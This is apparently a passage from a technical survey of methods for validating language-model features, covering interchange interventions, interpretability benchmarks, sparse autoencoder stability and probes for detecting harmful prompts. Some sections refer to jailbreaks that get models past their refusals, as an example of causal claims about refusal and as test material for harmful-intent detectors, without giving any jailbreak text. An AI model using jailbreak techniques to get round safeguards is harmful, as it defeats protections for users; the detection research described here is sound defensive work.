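If the input is a blue cube, at (−1, 1), and the source is a red egg, at (1, −1), interchanging colour gives (1, 1), and the network still outputs "cube". Ablating colour gives (0, 1), and steering it changes only the first number, so neither changes the output. Interchanging shape gives (−1, −1) and changes the output to "egg", so the network uses shape but never colour, even though colour is decodable.

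That conclusion applies only to the answers "egg" and "cube". A concept that has no effect on one kind of language model output may still affect another.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A feature is necessary for a behaviour if removing the feature removes the behaviour, and sufficient if switching the feature on produces it. A feature can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever its feature for violence or its feature for fraud is active, and a prompt activates both. Removing either feature alone leaves the refusal in place, so neither is necessary, but switching on either one in a harmless prompt produces a refusal, so each is sufficient.

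An intervention is specific if it doesn't change other behaviour. Without this condition the test would be too easy to pass, because a whole layer is both necessary and sufficient for almost everything the network does. If the network has to name all four kinds of object, replacing the layer's whole activation for a red egg with its activation for a blue cube changes the output from "regg" to "blube". This shows that the layer contains the relevant information, but the replacement doesn't separate colour from shape. Replacing only the colour information should change "regg" to "blegg".

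Specificity also matters when the direction comes from confounded data. The false "red" direction from the dataset of red eggs and blue cubes was (2, −2). Adding it to a blue cube at (−1, 1) gives (1, −1), and the network that only has to recognise shapes changes its answer to "egg". A researcher who trusted the label would conclude that colour affects the answer, when only the shape component changed it.

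### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used interchange interventions to compare methods on the same tasks in their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). Half of the benchmark concerns circuits and half concerns features. For the features half, they wrote a simple program for each task, called a causal model, that describes how a language model might solve it. A method then has to find features in the language model that play the same role as one of the program's variables.

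In two-digit addition, the program has a variable for carrying the one. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry, while 30 + 47 doesn't. If one runs the program on 17 + 25 but takes the carry from 30 + 47, it returns 32 instead of 42. The researchers do the same to the language model, replacing the candidate features with their values from 30 + 47. If the model also answers 32, the features have behaved like a carry. The score is the share of such pairs on which program and model agree:

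$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbf{1}\big[\,P_{X \leftarrow X(s)}(b) = M_{F \leftarrow F(s)}(b)\,\big]$$

Here $P$ is the program and $M$ is the language model, both running on the input $b$. The variable $X$ and the features $F$ take their values from the source $s$, and $N$ is the number of pairs.

Other tasks use multiple-choice questions, either about the colours of objects (MCQA) or from school science exams (ARC). For these, the program finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. RAVEL contains questions about the country, continent and language of cities. Another task uses the sentences in which one of two people receives an object, and has its own score based on errors in the model's output values.

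Mueller and colleagues compared several ways to find features. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains new directions to maximise the score on a training set. The other methods start with ready-made parts, such as neurons or SAE latents, and train a mask that selects which ones to interchange. Every method in the table except the last uses the causal model to choose features, but only DAS also uses it to construct them. The table gives percentages for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

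| Variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position of the answer (MCQA) | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Letter of the answer (MCQA) | 94 | 86 | 80 | 77 |
| Continent (RAVEL) | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| Country (RAVEL) | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Language (RAVEL) | 63 | 58 | 55 | 47 |
| Carry (addition) | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

RAVEL tests for specificity. Half of the questions ask about the attribute that the researchers are interchanging, so the answer should change, while the other half ask about a different attribute, so the answer should stay the same. A method that replaces the whole activation gets roughly the first half right and the second half wrong.

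DAS's lead is unsurprising because its training optimises the score. The comparison between neurons and SAE latents is more informative because the same procedure selected both, and the latents scored lower in every row. The gap is less consistent in the best single layer, where latents beat neurons by one point on three of the variables in Gemma 2 2B but trail elsewhere, sometimes by more than ten points.

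Still, people chose these variables, so an SAE that found different variables, ones the network actually uses, could also score badly. Mueller and colleagues limit their criticism to SAEs as a way to find *known* causal variables. Low scores on the addition task are also ambiguous. No method did better than chance on Gemma 2 2B, which reads numbers digit by digit, and there were only faint signs of a carry in Llama. The models may not use a carry at all, or they may store it in a form that the methods cannot express. The researchers also left out examples that the model answered wrongly, so the results describe only how it succeeds.

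Later entries raised some of the scores. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on an open competition in which one team submitted two extensions of DAS. Both pass the features through a non-linear function during training. On Llama, the simpler one raised the average for continent from 75 to 84, for country from 58 to 70, and for language from 63 to 72. For the carry, it scored 53, compared with 54 for DAS.

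The benchmark results are also not evidence against unlabelled methods in general. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) presents an unlabelled method that uses local geometry to describe activation space region by region. With the same kind of mask, it consistently beat the other unlabelled methods on MCQA and RAVEL and was often competitive with supervised ones. These results come from the validation set, which researchers may use for tuning, so they are weaker evidence than scores on the private test set.

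### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared methods on steering and on detecting concepts. In the steering test, a language model receives an ordinary instruction while the researchers push it towards a concept, such as baseball. Another model, GPT-4o, rates the answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

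$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer with three ratings of 2 scores 2. Lowering one rating to 1 reduces the score to 1.5, and a 0 on any rating makes the score 0. A method therefore gains nothing by filling the answer with mentions of baseball if the text no longer makes sense. This makes the score a rough check on specificity.

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by finetuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights. The difference of means did best at detection. SAEs were not competitive on either test, although Wu and colleagues cautioned that this result depends on the quality of the latents' labels. Methods that were better at detecting a concept were not reliably better at steering towards it. This fits the earlier example of two overlapping concepts, where reading and writing required different directions.

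A prompt doesn't identify any feature, so the success of prompting is little evidence of which features a network uses. That success matters more to someone who only wants to control the output. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) add in *Steering LLMs?* that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions.

Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether better labels would help SAEs. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and used the posts' user-assigned tags as labels. For each latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, they measured how often it was active in a post and how well that frequency predicted each tag. They discarded rare tags and latents that scored badly on a proxy for steering ability, then kept the 50 best matches.

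To steer, they set a latent to a chosen value $\alpha$ and added back the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. With $z_i$ for the latent's normal value and $d_i$ for its writing direction, the new activation is

$$h' = h + (\alpha - z_i)\,d_i$$

so the intervention moves the activation along a single direction. With these labels, SAEs came close to the score that Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small number of added weights. They still did worse than prompting. Latents chosen only because they responded to a tag, without the steering proxy, also produced the tagged concept surprisingly well.

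The result supports the suspicion that poor labels had hurt SAEs' performance, but other changes also favoured SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts with the best-matching latents, while AxBench users must steer towards whatever concept the benchmark supplies. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the strength $\alpha$ separately for each latent, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one value for all latents.

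*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) scored another sparse method in the same way. Its targets were the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education that runs from remembering to creating. The method scored highest on five levels, though its lead was sometimes small, such as 1.399 against 1.389 on "evaluate". All methods stayed below 0.51 on "remember", which requires a model to answer without its usual elaboration. Sparse features can evidently steer a model, so the low scores in the original benchmark partly reflect how researchers chose and applied the features.

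### The ladder of causal claims

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that successful steering confirms what a latent stands for, but Joshi and colleagues would allow only a weaker conclusion. They sort claims about networks using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, on which evidence for one rung does not establish a claim on the next. Their main example is refusal, including cases where a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards) makes the model comply.

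| Rung | Question | Evidence | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusals? | activations recorded on prompts that the model refused or answered | whether the model computes refusal from them |
| Intervention | Does changing these activations change how often the model refuses? | runs with and without the change | whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new jailbreaks |
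| Counterfactual | Would the model have refused this particular jailbreak if the activations had been different? | the effect on that prompt, given a statement of what else stays fixed | what happens on other prompts |

An accurate description of an SAE latent is first-rung evidence, since it predicts only whether the latent is active. Ablation and steering experiments provide second-rung evidence. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that the wording of roughly half could suggest a higher rung than the evidence supported. For instance, a paper might say that a layer "encodes" a concept after showing only that a probe can read it. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

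The second rung concerns only an intervention's average effect, while the third concerns its effect on each prompt. Suppose steering along a direction raises refusals from 40 to 60 out of 100 prompts. It may have switched 20 prompts from an answer to a refusal, or it may have switched 40 that way and 20 the other way. The average effect is the same, but in the second case the direction's effect is much less consistent than the label "refuse" suggests.

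Joshi and colleagues' view that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision seems too pessimistic for cases like this one. A researcher can run the same prompt with and without the change and see which of the 100 answers switched, whereas a doctor cannot observe the same patient both treated and untreated. But this comparison cannot determine which other parts of the network should be free to react to the change, and Joshi and colleagues are right that a counterfactual claim has to specify this.

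An intervention that works on some inputs can also fail on others. They cite studies in which edits to a model's knowledge reverted when someone paraphrased the question, and steering vectors behaved differently on unfamiliar data. To show that a steering direction is a variable of the network, they ask for evidence that its effect transfers to new inputs, stays confined to one concept and combines properly with the network's other computations.

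### Dormant directions

Steering can work along a direction that the network never normally uses. Suppose a network has to answer "red" or "blue", and the colour reaches the output by a route that bypasses the layer under study. Call this signal $u$, with 1 for red and −1 for blue. The layer itself has two numbers. The first copies the colour, but nothing later reads it. The second is zero for every picture. The network answers "red" if

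$$u + 2h_2 > 0$$

Adding 1 to $h_2$ turns every blue picture into "red", so steering succeeds with a number that plays no part in any ordinary answer.

Even an interchange intervention can mislead here. Mueller and colleagues favour this kind of intervention because it sets a part of the network only to values that the part actually takes. Along the diagonal direction, (0.71, 0.71), red pictures, at (1, 0), have a value of 0.71 and blue pictures, at (−1, 0), have a value of −0.71, so the direction detects colour perfectly. To give a blue picture the value of a red one, the intervention adds (1, 1), which moves the picture to (0, 1). The sum above becomes −1 + 2 = 1, and the network outputs "red". The reverse swap also works. The direction would therefore get a perfect interchange score in a layer that contributes nothing to the network's normal answers.

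The reading of 0.71 is ordinary, but no picture produces the activation (0, 1). If the researcher instead replaces both numbers with those of a red picture, the activation becomes (1, 0), the sum stays at −1 and the network still outputs "blue". When interchanging part of a layer changes the output but interchanging all of it does not, the partial intervention has probably created an artificial activation.

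### Several directions for one behaviour

A direction that controls a behaviour may not be the only one that does. If a later layer computes a score $w \cdot h$ from the activation $h$, then steering by adding $\alpha v$ to $h$ changes the score by $\alpha\, w \cdot v$. Any direction $v$ that isn't perpendicular to $w$ therefore changes the score, and even if $w \cdot v$ is small, a large enough $\alpha$ can make the change big enough to alter the behaviour.

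In the network that distinguishes only eggs from cubes, for example, adding (0, 1) and adding (1, 1) move the answer equally far towards "cube". Adding (1, 1) also changes the colour, but the network doesn't use colour, so its answer shows no side effect. Interchange distinguishes the two directions. A blue cube at (−1, 1) and a red egg at (1, −1) both have a value of zero along (1, 1), so swapping those values changes nothing, although swapping their shapes should change the answer for the cube to "egg".

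In a large network, some ambiguity will often remain after such tests. Joshi and colleagues use the term equivalence class for the set of explanations that the available experiments cannot distinguish. A concept may also occupy a plane or a larger subspace, and probes trained on different datasets can then find different directions within it, each partly right. How much of this ambiguity matters depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that finding the subspace shared by a group of related concepts may be enough for steering, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires separating those concepts.

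### Backup parts

Ablation, by contrast, can miss a part that the network uses. Suppose part A passes on a signal of strength 1, and part B supplies whatever is missing, so that B = ReLU(1 − A). The output, A + B, stays at 1 when A is set to zero.

| Experiment | A | B | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal run | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ablate A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
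| Ablate A and hold B at its normal value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose part A of a network carries the whole signal in a normal run, and part B takes over when A is ablated. Ablating either part alone leaves the output unchanged, so single ablations suggest that neither matters. Ablating both shows that the output depends on them together, and ablating A while holding B at its normal value shows what A contributes. Whether A is "necessary" depends on the question, because the network can produce the output without A, but A was responsible for the output in the normal run.

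Mueller and colleagues had a related problem when searching for circuits, because measuring the exact effect of each connection separately did not always give the best circuit. They suggest one reason: separate effects may not predict what happens when several connections are ablated at once. Testing all combinations would solve this in principle, but even 30 connections have more than a billion combinations.

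### Better interventions or another criterion

These cases give little reason to abandon the causal test, since in each one a further experiment corrected the first. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet, because only one is magnetised. Similarly, features that look the same under steering may differ under interchange. A single successful intervention is therefore weak support for the claim that the network uses a feature, and the support grows as the claim survives more kinds of intervention.

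Adding more interventions still leaves a problem, because researchers can also choose how to define the features. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible non-linear map from activations to features can find almost any variable, including some that the network doesn't have. The interchange experiment tests the network and the map together, so the map may supply the variable itself, just as a large probe can learn a task that the network never solved. In their competition, the more flexible of the two new methods did about as well as the simpler one, so there is no sign that flexibility alone produced the gains, but Arad and colleagues still ask for further controls.

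The causal test therefore needs a limit on how complicated the map may be, and researchers cannot determine that limit from interventions. Passing the test would show little about the network if any map were allowed. But a test that allowed only straight directions could miss a variable that the network stores in a more complicated form. Mueller and colleagues consider this as one possible explanation for the missing carry.

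## Features that other runs and methods also find

A latent can have an accurate description and a clear causal effect even if a second run of the same method would have produced a different latent in its place. Many researchers therefore also think a real feature should turn up again when they repeat the search with a different random seed (which sets the initial weights), dictionary size or algorithm. They can also generate artificial activations from features they chose and check whether the method recovers those features.

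### Stability, uniqueness and correctness

Repeated runs measure whether a method is stable, meaning that it returns the same features each time. They don't measure whether the features are unique, meaning that no other set fits the data and the method's assumptions equally well, or correct, meaning that they are the ones the network has.

An SAE trained on the layer of eggs and cubes can give consistent results across runs and still miss the features the network uses. The sparsity penalty favours one latent per kind of object (regg, rube, blegg and blube), even if the rest of the network uses colour and shape separately. No other set of four latents reconstructs the activations exactly with as low a penalty, so every run that finds this minimum returns the same four, whatever the seed.

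Runs can also agree because they started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect this helps explain why another group found such similar latents in adjacent layers.

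### Comparing two dictionaries

The latents in a dictionary have no fixed order, so researchers first have to work out which latent in one run corresponds to which in another. They usually measure the cosine similarity between two directions:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The simplest rule pairs each latent with its most similar counterpart, but several latents can then share a partner. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which gives every latent a different partner and maximizes the average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by reading direction and matching by writing direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

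The two dictionaries for the eggs and cubes show what this threshold allows. These are the cosines between their writing directions:

| | regg (0.71, −0.71) | rube (0.71, 0.71) | blegg (−0.71, −0.71) | blube (−0.71, 0.71) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| red (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| blue (−1, 0) | −0.71 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| egg (0, −1) | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| cube (0, 1) | −0.71 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.71 |

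One of the best pairings matches red with regg, blue with blube, egg with blegg and cube with rube. Each pair has a cosine of 0.71, so the writing directions would pass the threshold even though one dictionary lists properties and the other lists objects. None would pass at a threshold of 0.75.

In a large network, a cosine of 0.7 is far above chance. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, typically have a cosine of about 0.02. But a latent that combines two equally strong, perpendicular concepts has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them in any number of dimensions. Two latents can therefore match at 0.7 even if one represents "blue" and the other "blue square".

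### Different random seeds

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that SAE training was robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose later found less agreement. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on a layer of Pythia 160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%.

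The share of latents without a counterpart in another run fell only slowly as more runs were added. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. ReLU SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. The older studies used small ReLU dictionaries, which partly explains the earlier optimism.

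Many of the unshared latents had good descriptions. One responded to definite articles and other words common in legal language, and its description scored 0.91 on the detection test. The latent it was paired with in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.27 and a poor description about punctuation. A single run therefore misses some describable latents that another run finds.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each latent reappears across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the initial weights, and counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a latent with a similar writing direction. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The average latent reappeared in roughly 75%. That is much higher than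 the 42% for Pythia, but the two figures come from different models and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues did not require the reading directions to match.

The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones. To allow for this, the researchers switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but switching off the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions. Descriptions of unstable latents also mentioned substrings more often (39% compared with 11%).

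The kind of SAE made a large difference. The versions in this table had about 60 active latents per token:

| SAE | Variance explained | Latents found in nearly every run | Latents found in almost no other run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with penalty | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 88% | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 89% | 52% | 10% |

More training reduced the unstable share for TopK, but it levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

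When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, but descriptions could still score highly. For this model at least, stability is a better sign than a description score that structure came from training.

The overlap between SAEs also depends on how much data they were trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, a BatchTopK SAE (a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents) shared 2% of its latents with the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although its reconstructions were already close to the reference's after 5 million. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched latents have the same position in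 both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs started from the same weights. The overlap might have been lower with different seeds.

### Different dictionary sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a large enough dictionary would list a network's true features. They called a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of its members can be split further). They tested completeness and atomicity separately.

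"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether smaller dictionaries are complete. It trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Adding a latent usually improved the reconstruction if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, which means it supplied information the smaller dictionary lacked. Adding a more similar latent usually made the reconstruction worse because it duplicated information already there, though it could replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

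The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 that counted as new compared with the SAE half its size. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, while the larger SAE's rose by 0.29. Each larger SAE that the researchers compared in this way added new latents, so the smaller ones were incomplete.

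To test whether latents are atomic, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 writing directions of an existing one, as if the directions were activations. This meta-SAE had 2,304 items and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into items for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the items, a language model picked the original latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The items also resembled the latents of small SAEs trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

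This is good evidence that large dictionaries contain combinations, as expected from the sparsity penalty. It is weaker evidence about how GPT-2 represents Einstein. The meta-SAE captured only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest may include whatever separates Einstein from other famous German scientists. The meta-SAE is also an SAE, so its items are no more certain to be atomic than the latents it splits. Leask and colleagues left open whether canonical units exist, and advised researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits their task.

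### Artificial data with known features

Comparing dictionaries with one another cannot show which is right. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* therefore tested four kinds of SAE on artificial activations made from known features. The researchers drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the features, and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, to match the data.

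In the easier version, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For example, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, so the other three SAEs' failures weren't due to a lack of information in the data. The researchers suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents per input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

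In the more realistic version, some features were tens of thousands of times more common than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three each recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

That low percentage is less surprising than it sounds. The frequencies ranged over 4.3 powers of ten and were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 9% of features account for a large share of all occurrences:

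$$1 - 10^{-4.3 \times 0.09} \approx 0.59$$

An SAE that found exactly those features would recover only 9% of the list but 59% of the occurrences. The higher figure doesn't help someone searching for a rare feature, such as one for an unusual kind of deception. Counting occurrences also wouldn't improve the results of the easier version, where every feature was equally common.

The features in both versions occurred independently, unlike concepts in real text. The researchers therefore repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with correlated features, and measured the average cosine between each true feature and its nearest latent. With 100 active latents, TopK scored 0.83, JumpReLU 0.50, BatchTopK 0.49 and Matryoshka 0.38, although all four explained at least 84% of the variance. Matryoshka SAEs scored lowest even though they reduce absorption on first letters.

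These results also show that one method can be at least as stable as another and still be much less correct. JumpReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs on GPT-2 but much worse at recovering known features from artificial data. BatchTopK SAEs were about as stable as TopK SAEs but recovered far fewer known features.

### Partly random dictionaries

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so for real activations the researchers trained ordinary SAEs and compared them with restricted versions in which part of the dictionary stayed random. If the restricted versions did equally well on a standard test, a high score on that test would be poor evidence that an SAE had learned the right directions.

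In one restricted version, the writing directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, they could move, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In a further version, the reading directions stayed fixed. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Accuracy of a probe on one latent | Score for editing facts (RAVEL) |
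| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Writing directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Writing directions fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Reading directions fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Descriptions of latents scored 0.88 when the writing directions stayed near their random start, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. No single baseline matches the trained SAEs on every test, and the headline comparison takes the best baseline separately for each one, so the paper's conclusion that its baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. Across 30 comparisons on two models, the fully trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on probing and in 20 on editing. Still, many of the gaps are so small that the scores alone are unconvincing.

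The baseline that stayed near its random start is also less random than it appears. Let $r$ be a latent's random starting direction and $f$ a real feature's direction. In a large space the two are almost perpendicular, so the latent can move to

$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

This satisfies the restriction, since its cosine with $r$ is 0.8, but its cosine with $f$ is 0.6. The researchers calculated that a random start has essentially no chance of having a cosine of 0.8 or more with any particular feature. That rules out a close match, but every latent could still learn a substantial part of a feature.

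The reading directions in this baseline were also trained. Descriptions and probes depend on when a latent is active, which these directions determine, so good scores on those tests are unsurprising. When the reading directions were frozen, a stricter control, only about 30% of latents had description scores above 0.7, while probing accuracy was still 0.64, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Among tens of thousands of random latents, some will correlate with almost any concept.

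*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* presents its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. It recommends training the same baselines alongside every new design and reporting the gap between the design and the baselines on each test.

### When the data can settle the answer

Some disagreements between runs would remain even with unlimited data and perfect training, because more than one set of features can fit the same activations. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and the assumptions allow only one answer, apart from harmless changes such as reordering the features.

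*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) applies this idea to features by treating concepts as hidden causes of activations. In one example, there are only two possible activations, u and v, and each occurs half the time. One explanation is that concepts c and d are equally common, c always produces u, and d always produces v. Another is that concept a is present 75% of the time and produces u in two thirds of those cases and v in the rest, while concept b is present 25% of the time and always produces v. This also gives u half the time, since ¾ × ⅔ = ½.

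Under the first explanation, v always indicates d; under the second, it is equally likely to indicate a or b. No amount of further data can show which explanation is correct. If we assume that every concept always produces the same activation, only the first explanation is possible. The answer is then unique, though it is correct only if the assumption is true.

The same problem arises with directions. Suppose the concepts' values $c$ are independent, each following a standard bell curve, and the activation is $Gc$ for some matrix $G$. The activations then form a cloud whose shape depends only on $GG^\top$. Rotating the concepts with any rotation matrix $R$ leaves that shape unchanged:

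$$(GR)(GR)^\top = G\,RR^\top G^\top = GG^\top$$

The data can reveal the space that the concepts occupy, but not their individual directions within it. One way to choose among the possible directions is to assume sparsity, which favours those along which most values are zero.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data learn the same dictionary, up to reordering, as both samples grow, if four conditions hold: the runs have the same objective, the samples represent the same data, training reaches the best solution, and all best solutions contain the same features. If the dictionaries persistently disagree, at least one condition fails. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to training, which can settle in many different local optima instead of reaching the best solution. Gerasimov and colleagues suspect that the best solutions themselves contain different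 features, at least for the latents that almost never reappear.

### Artefacts or alternative descriptions

Critics can take the instability as a sign that many latents are artefacts of a particular training run. The least stable latents for GPT-2 fit this view fairly well, since they are rare, mostly respond to fragments of text and have little effect on the model's predictions. The interpretable but unshared latents for Pythia fit it less well, although a good description alone does not show that a latent is real.

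Others reply that several descriptions can be valid at once, just as a map can use latitude and longitude or a grid rotated relative to them. Consistent with this, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents from one run occupied much the same subspace as those from another, though few individual directions matched.

They reproduced the pattern with artificial data made from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. The SAEs reliably found the other 80, but a latent in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. The runs broadly agreed on the plane but disagreed on the directions within it. Instability can therefore come from real structure, but the disagreeing latents here were not equally valid descriptions, because the data came from 20 particular directions that the SAEs had missed. A further analysis partly recovered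 those directions from the same data, so the method was at least partly at fault.

The claim that several descriptions are valid therefore needs separate evidence. Colour and shape are as valid a description as the four kinds of object, because each can be translated into the other and both predict the network's answers. For two SAEs, researchers would need a rule that expresses one run's latents in terms of the other's and correctly predicts the effects of changing those latents. The meta-SAE is a partial translation between dictionary sizes, and the shared subspace in GPT-2 shows that a translation between seeds may exist. Paulo and Belrose did not try to translate the 35% of Pythia latents that appeared in only one of nine dictionaries, so those latents could be either artefacts or parts of an alternative description.

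Researchers who want to study individual latents can at least select those that reappear across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear, and tuned it briefly. The new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable latents. But this method would keep all four object latents for the eggs and cubes, because they reappear in every run.

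## Features that help with a practical task

Even if a dictionary reappears in every run, its latents may not be the network's own units. Some researchers set that question aside and judge features by whether they let someone do a task better than simpler tools do. The task, such as flagging dangerous requests to a chatbot, should make sense to people with no interest in interpretability.

Much depends on the simpler tools, usually called baselines. The benefit of adding SAEs to a toolkit is

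$$\text{gain} = (\text{best score with SAEs available}) - (\text{best score without them})$$

so a weak baseline produces a gain as easily as a good SAE does. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran into this when they compared probes on SAE latents with ordinary probes. When both kinds read only the last token of a text, the SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's highest value over the whole text raised that to 19.6%. The researchers then gave the ordinary probes access to the whole text too, by training them to decide how much weight each token should get, and the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent wins had come from comparing a method that read the whole text with one that didn't.

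An earlier Anthropic study reported a slight advantage for SAE probes. Its baseline also used the whole text, but it took the highest value that each coordinate of the activation reached across the text. Individual coordinates probably have no special meaning, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that this kind of baseline works poorly.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had worked extensively on SAEs and wanted to know whether that work was proving useful. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A prompt counted as harmful if the user was asking for something harmful, including when a jailbreak got the model to comply.

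The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The researchers made the task harder by adding jailbreaks to some harmful prompts. They also turned some harmful-looking prompts into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. This gave them 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 for validation.

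They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources. These included two jailbreaks that were not in the training data and two new ways of making a prompt harmless: asking the model to repeat the text in capitals or to list synonyms for its key words.

Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to have an advantage on the unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary probe is dense, meaning it can give weight to every number in the activation, including those that reflect quirks of the training set. The researchers hoped that a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents would have to rely on signs of harm that also appear outside that set.

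The results went the other way. In the table, the figures for reconstructions come from subtracting the reported losses from the dense probe's scores.

| Probe | Familiar prompts (AUROC) | Unfamiliar prompts (AUROC) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dense, on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Dense, on the public SAE's reconstructions | 0.998 | about 0.95 |
| Dense, on reconstructions by an SAE finetuned on chats | 0.998 | about 0.96 |
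| On about 20 latents | nearly perfect | clearly below the dense probe |
| On the single best latent | much worse, even on the training set | below the dense probe |

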